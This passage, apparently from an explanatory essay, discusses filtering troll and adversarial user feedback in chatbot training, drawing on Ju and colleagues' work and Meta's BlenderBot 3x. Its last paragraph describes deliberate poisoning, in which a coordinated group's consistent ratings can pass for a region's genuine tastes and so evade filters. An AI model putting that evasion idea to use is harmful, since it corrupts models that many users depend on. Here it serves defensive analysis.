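Combining the two steps removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. Against the disguised pattern, all three filters made the model worse than using no filter. Even with ordinary trolls, only 54% of the labels that the combined filter discarded should have been discarded.

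Removing suspicious users helped much less with real feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe BlenderBot 3x, which Meta trained on conversations with BlenderBot 3. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial, meaning people who tested the chatbot's limits or sent toxic messages. A reward model trained on users' raw thumbs ratings classified 80.7% of test replies correctly, and removing suspicious users raised this to 82.0%.

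One reason may be that people who insult a chatbot can still rate it honestly. Paid workers agreed with 81% of the thumbs-up ratings in adversarial conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. A reward model trained on the workers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels. But the test used replies on which three such workers had agreed, which favoured a model trained on their judgements.

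BlenderBot 3x improved much more than the filter's small effect would suggest. Paid workers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and users also gave it more thumbs-up. But Xu and colleagues also trained it on the workers' labels and public safety data, used hand-written rules to spot poor replies, and retrained it three times. They did not train a full-size version without the filter, so it's unclear how much of the 9-point gain came from filtering.

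The amount of hostility also depended on who came to the site. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations in a small trial before launch than after the launch drew media attention, when many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. Ju and colleagues expect trolls to behave differently in different settings, as they did with Tay and with Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot in China. A filter tuned on American users may therefore work poorly elsewhere.

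Ju and colleagues' method of filtering users may remove honest feedback, as may the quality filters that Jin and colleagues applied to users' complaints. Ju and colleagues could treat disagreement as error because each message had a correct label, but preferences have no such label. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users live in a region where people prefer formal answers, and everyone else prefers casual ones. A model trained on all the ratings will predict casual preferences. Most ratings from the region will disagree with those predictions, so the method will discard the users who gave them.

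In deliberate poisoning, people submit misleading feedback to change a model. If a large group of them rates consistently, it can look like a region with unusual tastes. Ratings alone may not distinguish the two, so before discarding or trusting such a group's ratings, a developer should put the same questions to a panel of people it has recruited and verified in that region.
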